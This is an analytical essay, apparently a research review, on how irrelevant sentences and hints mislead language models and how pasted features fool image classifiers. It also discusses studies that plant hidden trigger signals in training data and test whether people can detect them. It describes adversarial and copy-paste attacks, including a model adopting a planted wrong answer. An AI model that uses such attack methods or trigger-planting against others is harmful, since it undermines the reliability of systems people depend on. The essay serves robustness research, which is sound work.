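Direct reruns of the kiwi clauses or the cat fact on the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes GSM-Symbolic questions with added clauses in its tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. In the benchmark's standard versions, however, these clauses change the answer, for example by lowering the price of a phone call after 25 minutes, so they test whether a model can handle another step rather than ignore irrelevant information.

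The closest evidence comes from similar tests on other tasks. *QMFOL* (2026) tests models on 576 logic problems with different numbers of distractors. With 20 distractors, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.65% to 98.78%, or from 2 wrong answers to 7. The smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 76.7% to 50.3%. Adding distractors changed some answers from wrong to right, but it changed more from right to wrong.

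Decoys made almost no difference in *P-ContextBench* (2026), which tests whether models can use records about a person. When decoys made up 30% of the material, accuracy on three groups of tasks fell from 50.0% to 49.7%, a drop that could easily be chance. The models were already failing half of these tasks, so the main difficulty must have been something other than the decoys.

Smaller models still have serious trouble with arithmetic. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models scored 14 to 20 percentage points lower on maths problems in Bangla when the problems contained distractors. Scores fell most when the distractors were quantities belonging to a related person or thing, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding about shared words.

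*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) compares 38 models on 60 tasks from an economics exam with misleading passages and concludes that reasoning gives no protection. Its estimates are less definite. Models without a reasoning mode lost 2.6 percentage points more than models that reason by default, with a standard error of 3.0, so the true difference could plausibly be zero or as large as eight points. The two groups also consist of different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

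The effect of irrelevant sentences appears to have become small in the strongest models on problems they can otherwise solve, but to persist in smaller models and on some harder tasks. This conclusion is tentative because the tasks have changed along with the models. A model that ignores 20 irrelevant statements in a logic problem might still subtract the smaller kiwis in an arithmetic problem where their size is irrelevant.

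### Longer and shorter reasoning

Irrelevant text may also change how long a model reasons. Rajeev and colleagues measured how often an answer grew past a given multiple of its original length when they added one of their phrases:

| Model | More than 1.5 times as long | More than twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% |
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% |
| Smaller model trained on R1's answers | 42.2% | 32.5% |

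In one geometry problem, R1's response grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. But the length of a reasoning model's responses to the same question can vary considerably, so the table should also include percentages for repeated attempts without an added phrase. If 10% of o1's answers without an added phrase were also more than twice as long as a previous attempt, the phrases wouldn't have slowed it down.

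*Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes the opposite effect, in which irrelevant context makes models reason less. The context in that paper, such as a passage of Shakespeare or many turns of unrelated conversation, was thousands of tokens long. A single odd sentence may have a different effect from a long irrelevant document.

More reasoning doesn't always help a model ignore a distractor. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested this by adding sentences from mathematical puzzles to simple counting questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when the model set its own reasoning length. This pattern disappeared when the experiment controlled the length, so R1 may have reasoned longer on questions that were already harder for it. Claude Opus 4's accuracy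 declined in both settings, which makes it more likely that the extra reasoning contributed.

### When a distraction is an association

To tell an association from general distraction, one has to look at which wrong answers the model gives. Let $a^*$ be the wrong answer that a proposed association predicts, such as 185 kiwis. Let $s$ be the inserted sentence and $s_0$ a neutral sentence of the same length. The effect of the association is

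$$A = P(a^* \mid s) - P(a^* \mid s_0)$$

and the rest of the increase in errors is general distraction:

$$D = \big[P(\text{wrong} \mid s) - P(\text{wrong} \mid s_0)\big] - A$$

The predicted answer $a^*$ has the same role as the target class in an image attack. Suppose the error rate is 2% with the neutral sentence and 6% with the distractor. If all four extra wrong answers per 100 are $a^*$, $A$ is 4 percentage points and $D$ is zero. If they are scattered among other answers, $A$ is zero and the sentence has only distracted the model.

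No published result for these insertions comes with a full calculation of this kind, but the individual examples allow a rough classification:

| Inserted text | What happened | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Lower score for the correct answer | General distraction |
| Sentences in GSM-IC | Lower accuracy, depending on shared words | Unclear without the wrong answers |
| Five small kiwis | Total minus five | Association |
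| Savings advice in a question about revenue | Answer consistent with setting aside 20% | Association, or a changed question |
| Savings advice in a question about a function | Error unrelated to 20% | General distraction or chance |
| Cat fact in a question about coins | Error unrelated to cats | General distraction or chance |
| "Around 175" in a question about a triangle | The answer 175 | Following a hint |

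The first row comes from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), which shows that irrelevant or even random text slightly lowered the score of the correct next word in nearly all the models tested. Random tokens have no consistent meaning that a model could associate with anything. Related text sometimes helped. After a sentence about the language spoken in Russia, one model became more likely to complete a sentence about Argentina's language with "Spanish" instead of "love" or "football".

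The savings advice shows why a phrase doesn't always fit into one category. In the revenue question, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in 10 months. She needs a monthly profit of $2,500, so her revenue is $4,000. With the advice added, the model answered $4,625, which is correct if she can use only 80% of her profit to recover the cost (2,500 ÷ 0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625). The model seems to have used the 20%, but a person might also read the advice as a condition of the question.

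In the question about a function, which included the same advice, R1 made a different kind of mistake. It noted that the function is defined only for positive numbers, but wrongly decided that part of the interval in the question could lie outside that range. It did not use the 20% in its answer. The mistake in the cat example also has no obvious connection to the added sentence. The question asks for the chance of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips when the first two are heads. The correct answer is 7/128, but the model answered 7/32, which is four times too large. It may have divided by the one-in-four chance of two heads although the question had already assumed them, which is a common error in probability.

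A hint that the answer might be around 175 produced a more specific error. In a triangle problem whose answer is 61, R1's reasoning reached a contradiction, cited the hint, and gave 175 as the answer. But the hint states the wrong answer directly, much as the note on the apple read "iPod". The hint doesn't always have this effect. In another published example, the answer changed from 171.43 to the correct 160, so either the hint helped or the paper lists the two answers in the wrong order.

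Some evidence from inside a model suggests that distractors enter into its calculation. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that a small Qwen reasoning model attended much more to the distractors when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. Attention measures how strongly the model draws on each token as it writes. It doesn't show what the model did with the distractors, and some questions may both draw attention to the distractor and be harder for other reasons.

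A more direct approach is to check each step. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems from graphs of how the quantities depend on one another, so they knew which steps each solution required. Distractors affected both the choice of steps and the accuracy of the arithmetic. A learned association would be expected to make a model use an irrelevant quantity, while mistakes in adding the right numbers look more like general distraction.

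For the kiwis, one could distinguish two possible associations by changing the clause and predicting the answers in advance. The model may have learned that any number in a question must be used, or only that "smaller" means subtraction:

| Clause about Sunday's kiwis | If every number must be used | If "smaller" means subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Five were smaller than average | 185 or 195 | 185 |
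| Seven were smaller than average | 183 or 197 | 183 |
| Five had a leaf attached | 185 or 195 | 190 |
| A few were smaller than average | 190 | 190, as there is no amount to subtract |

A model that is merely distracted should give various wrong answers that don't depend on the number in the clause. The predictions would also have to hold for questions about other things, such as pencils or bus tickets, and ideally for several models. GSM-Symbolic's templates make it easy to vary the numbers, so the main extra work would be to record the wrong answers instead of just counting them.

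## Could people have found these associations by inspecting the data?

The claim that nobody could have guessed that a traffic light makes a classifier label a bee as a fly can mean several things. The association may be absent from the training pictures, so that looking at them wouldn't help. It may be present but too rare or too scattered for anyone to notice in a reasonable time. Or it may be easy to see, and nobody had looked. Each meaning needs its own evidence:

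| Meaning of "could not have guessed" | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The association is absent from the data | The feature is no more common in pictures of the target class than in others, yet it raises the target's score |
| It is present but impractical to notice | The feature does go with the class, but people who search the pictures for a realistic time miss it |
| Nobody had looked | People who search the pictures find it quickly |

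A copy-paste attack tests the network, not the training pictures, so its success isn't evidence for any of these over the others. To test for absence, someone has to count how often the feature appears with each class, as Wallace and colleagues did for words. A program can count words directly, but ImageNet labels only one object per picture, so someone would first have to mark every wok that contains noodles.

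### Sorting the known cases

Without such counts, the known attacks can only be sorted by plausibility:

| Pasted feature and error | What pictures of the target class probably show | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Noodles: frying pan → wok | Woks with noodles in them | Co-occurrence |
| Young child: tandem bicycle → tricycle | Children on tricycles | Co-occurrence |
| Cat: envelope → carton | Cats sitting in boxes | Co-occurrence |
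| Baseball: grey whale → great white shark | Red and white mouths, but no baseballs | Features the network fails to separate |
| Black and white bird → killer whale | Black and white whales, but no such birds | Features the network fails to separate |
| Traffic light: bee → fly | Flies, but few traffic lights | Unclear, probably features the network fails to separate |

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell split SNAFUE's results in much the same way. They attribute the errors involving cats and children to dataset bias, and say that others, such as red or orange cars that pass for a fiddler crab, are "presumably" due to the network treating different things as equivalent. They report no count of cats in carton pictures, so the split is their interpretation of the photographs. Carter and colleagues also give no count to support their suspected explanation for the noodles. They call the detector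 that responds to both baseballs and sharks a "multi-use" feature.

The split also depends on how one names the feature. ImageNet probably doesn't tend to show red cars with fiddler crabs, but its fiddler crab pictures may well tend to contain orange things, because the crabs themselves are often orange. Someone who looked through those pictures could have noticed the colour and guessed that other orange objects would mislead the classifier. The same might be true of flies and small coloured circles. If the discs work as well as the traffic light in the earlier test of colour and shape, "coloured circles" is the feature to count in the fly pictures.

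Trying the same paste on other networks, as Mu and Andreas did with the igloo, doesn't fully settle the cause of an error either. Networks of similar design might all make the same error because they fail to separate the same features, such as those of orange crabs and orange cars.

### What researchers find in the training pictures

ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures in each of its 1,000 classes, so looking at every picture for one second would take about 360 hours. Researchers who search the data therefore let a network choose which pictures to look at. This works better than one might expect from the claim that people "could not have guessed" these associations.

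Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, examined neurons in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each of 232 classes, they took the five neurons that contributed most to the class score and found the five pictures that activated each neuron most. Five crowdworkers per neuron looked at these pictures, with heatmaps, and judged whether the neuron responded to the object itself, to a separate object or to the background. By majority vote, they judged that 160 of the 1,160 neurons responded to something other than the object. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one such neuron, including "band aid", where a neuron responded to fingers.

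They then added noise to the relevant parts of pictures to test whether ordinary networks used these features. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious features lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any part of the duck itself lowered it by less than 5%.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, covered all 1,000 classes. Single neurons often respond to several things, so they looked for combinations. For one class, they multiplied each activation by its weight in the class score and found the directions in which the results varied most across the class's training pictures. The score $f_k$ of class $k$ for a picture $x$ then splits into

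$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of direction $l$. If 15% of the hummingbird pictures contain a bird feeder, the feeder is likely to get a direction of its own, and pictures with a high $\alpha_l$ will show feeders.

For each class, a machine-learning researcher looked at ten directions, each shown with five training pictures and an image optimized to raise $\alpha_l$. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

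To check these associations, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked 9 million photographs from another collection by $\alpha_l$ and kept those that showed the feature without the object. Four networks labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus as koalas. Two of the photographs showed bees sitting on a feeder, and the networks still labelled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. These two photographs closely resemble copy-paste attacks on images of bees, except that the feeder was already in the scene.

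The feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures. If a feature appears in a share $q$ of a class's pictures, someone who looks at $n$ of them at random will see it at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. Someone who looked at 20 hummingbird pictures would therefore have had a 96% chance of seeing a feeder, compared with 18% for a feature in 1% of the pictures. They wouldn't have known that the network relied on the feeder, but they could have tested that in minutes, so this association seems to have been missed because nobody had looked.

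Inspection with the wrong tool can still miss an association. Neuhaus and colleagues compared their directions with single neurons in the same network, at five per class, and the neurons didn't reveal the feeder for "hummingbird", the graffiti or the eucalyptus. Bender, Kunz and colleagues, working with a different classifier, found receding tracks for freight cars but not graffiti. None of these lists should be taken as complete.

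Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set from 100 of their features, with 75 photographs for each, and measured how well networks could tell photographs with only the feature from real pictures of the class. The score is the chance that a network gives the real picture the higher probability for the class, so 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.63 for their adversarially trained ResNet50, 0.85 for a vision transformer trained on the same 1,000 classes, and 0.92 for a version of that transformer first trained on about 21,000 classes, including some, such as bird feeder, that are spurious features of the original 1,000. Photographs were included only if at least two of four networks got them wrong, so the scores don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use. But the same features mislead many networks, which is what one would expect if the training pictures are to blame.

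Both methods need the network's activations as well as the data, and both show people some optimized images. But Neuhaus and colleagues think the training pictures and the directions would in principle be enough to identify the features, and they use the optimized images mainly to judge how harmful those features are.

A confusion matrix records the average probability that a network gives to each class for pictures of every other class. SNAFUE used one to choose its 5,000 similar pairs, so the search that found the cats began with a data-based tool. The matrix could have shown that the network tends to confuse photocopiers with printers, but not that a cat makes this worse. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so if a network mislabels five photocopiers as printers, a person has just those five pictures to search for a common cause.

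Some attack findings, such as noodles in a wok and a feeder beside a hummingbird, are like the features on these lists because they are objects that often appear with the labelled one. The overlap in particular cases is unknown, but it would be easy to measure by checking how many of the 322 features appear in SNAFUE's photographs for the same target class. The baseball is different because both lists come from pictures of one class at a time, and looking only at sharks would not reveal it. Carter and colleagues found it on a map made from a million training pictures of all classes. So people can find even a shared detector through the data if they compare the network's activations across classes.

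### More recent searches

Training data made of pictures and captions isn't sorted by class, so there is no folder of fly pictures to look through. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of spurious correlations in large vision-language models, notes that these models train on more diverse data than earlier models and no longer learn to predict the labels of a single task.

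Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, get around this by looking at what a model retrieves. They take a set of pictures, such as faces, and ask a vision-language model to rank them for a query, such as "person". A captioning program describes every picture, and a language model lists the things mentioned. For each thing $e$, the method compares its share of the top-ranked pictures with its share of the whole set:

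$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

When the AIMV2 model ranked faces for the query "person", Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top-ranked faces than in the full set, and smiling faces were 12.3 points more common. Of 15 such results that could be checked on a second collection of faces, 14 went in the same direction.

The captioner may have biases of its own, but Parent and colleagues show that this needn't matter. Suppose it mentions a smile in a share $a$ of the pictures that have one and, wrongly, in a share $b$ of those that don't. If smiles have a true share $p$, captions mention them in a share $b + (a-b)p$. Subtracting one such share from another gives

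$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (a-b)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, a true gap of 20 points appears as 14 points in the same direction. This assumes that the captioner has the same error rates on the top-ranked pictures as on the rest. If AIMV2 ranked clear close-ups higher, and the captioner detected smiles more reliably in close-ups, the gap could be false. A real gap might also come from something that accompanies smiling. The method finds candidate associations, and testing whether the smile itself matters would still require changing the smile and nothing else.

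Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a second network to imitate parts of a vision transformer using features that are mostly inactive. They read the connections between features from the second network's weights and use them to identify likely shortcuts automatically, without anyone having to suggest candidates first. In a test on 50 ImageNet classes, removing the ten most strongly connected features per class reduced a CLIP model's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while removing random features did not reduce it.

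### Combinations that no dataset contains

Casper and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that synthesizing features is useful because a dataset can't show how a network treats something the dataset lacks. They add that when an interpretability tool depends on pictures the user already has, simply examining how the network handles those pictures may work as well as the tool, or better.

The argument is strongest for combinations of objects. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs of a main object and a second object. If the pairs were spread evenly, the roughly 1.3 million training pictures would include little more than one picture per pair, and they aren't spread evenly. Many pictures will show forks with food, and perhaps none will show a traffic light beside a bee.

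Methods that rely on the data can miss such pairs by design. Carter and colleagues say their map doesn't help people think about new combinations of features. Chen and colleagues multiply the strength of each connection by how often the two features are active together, because many strong connections between features that rarely occur together seem to be interference. This is sensible for describing normal behaviour, but it gives two features that never occur together a connection of zero, however strongly one would affect the other if someone pasted them into the same picture.

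SNAFUE also draws on a finite collection, so it can't find an object missing from its 265,457 candidates. But the collection only needs to contain the cat and the photocopier separately, because pasting combines them in one image.

But then pasting accounts for much of what the argument credits to synthesis. One could paste random photographs, or photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues' directions rank highly, without using a BigGAN patch. Neuhaus and colleagues' sorted collection was about 34 times the size of SNAFUE's. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell defend their search as much more efficient than trying every photograph, which is true, but this is a weaker claim than that the search finds associations people couldn't find by inspecting the data. Without a control using random photographs, it is hard to say how much the synthetic patches add.

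### Looking for something unknown

A feature is much harder to notice if nobody has told you what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they used what is essentially a copy-paste test: they added the signal to other pictures and checked that the label changed to that class more than 85% of the time.

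They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

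| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Network with planted signal, no warning | Network with planted signal, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of influential pixels (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity to chosen concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective when the signal is unknown. That is slightly stronger than the medians support, since two of the explanations lowered the median rating by a point, to 3, even without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, which suggests that people were unsure, not that they had found the hospital tag. The pixel maps also tended to highlight the planted signal in networks that didn't use it, so they could raise false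 alarms.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all.

The experiment doesn't show that people can't find shortcuts in data, because participants weren't given the training pictures and time to look through them. The closest condition showed them influential training pictures, and they rated the faulty network and the normal one the same. Synthesis did better in the SaTML competition, where two teams named all four secret triggers without any options to choose from. However, they were specialists with plenty of time, and both had a clean network for comparison.

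### Hindsight

Few people would have predicted that cats make a network label envelopes as cartons, though the error seems obvious once they hear about it and think of cats in boxes.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) found that people given a choice of labels could often match a strange image to the label a network had assigned to it. But the researchers doubt that people could easily name the label without some idea of the options. They also admit that they couldn't tell in advance which images people would decipher. The trojan survey gave people eight options per question, so it has the same weakness as evidence of what they would have guessed on their own.

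Hindsight affects the strange cases as well. The traffic light is the best-known example partly because it seems hard to guess, and duller results are less likely to appear in a paper's first figure. Carter and colleagues report that their map revealed the effective patches before they knew to look for them. This is good evidence that the map led to the discovery, but it doesn't show that looking through the training pictures for an afternoon would have failed. For the noodles, it might well have worked. Hindsight also affects the table that sorts the known cases, because cats in cartons are easy to imagine after hearing the answer.

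### A study that could decide it

The way around hindsight is to make people commit themselves first. A suitable study could run as follows:

1. Choose pairs of source and target classes at random, without checking whether anyone has attacked them.
2. Assign people at random to one of four groups. They get only the class names, a random sample of training pictures, training pictures chosen with the help of the network's activations and mistakes, or BigGAN patches.
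3. Give everyone the same time per pair, and have them write down three features that they expect to cause the error.
4. Have someone who doesn't know the groups find several new photographs of each feature and paste them into unused source pictures, along with unrelated photographs of the same size in the same places.
5. Count a prediction as correct if the named feature raises the target's score clearly more than the unrelated photographs do.
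6. For each correct prediction, count how often the feature appears in the target's training pictures.

The group given only class names shows which associations people can guess from what they already know, such as that children ride tricycles. If this group does as well as the others, the others learned little from the data or the patches.

The last step is to decide which meaning of "could not have guessed" fits the result. Suppose people shown the patches name a feature that works, and people shown the training pictures miss it. If the feature is more common in the target's pictures than elsewhere, it was present but hard to notice. If it isn't, the association was absent from the data, at least under that name. If the people shown the training pictures find the feature too, then people could have found it by inspecting the data, but nobody had looked.

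The study wouldn't have to be very large. If 20% of 200 predictions made from patches were correct, compared with 10% of 200 made from training pictures, the difference would be nearly three times its standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A real study would need more predictions, because those made by the same person or about the same pair aren't independent. The study would also favour objects over settings, because a snowy background is hard to paste.

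No published study appears to have tested whether people could find these associations by inspecting the data. The closest experiments each omit part of that test. Borowski and colleagues found that photographs helped people predict a network's activations better than synthetic images did, but participants predicted one channel's response rather than an error. The 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues compared nine tools for making or finding trigger images but had no group that looked at the training pictures. For text, Wallace and colleagues compared an attack with the data and found that simple word counts recovered many of the triggers for sentence pairs but few of those for "why" questions. A program did the counting, so the result doesn't show whether a person looking at the data would have noticed these associations.
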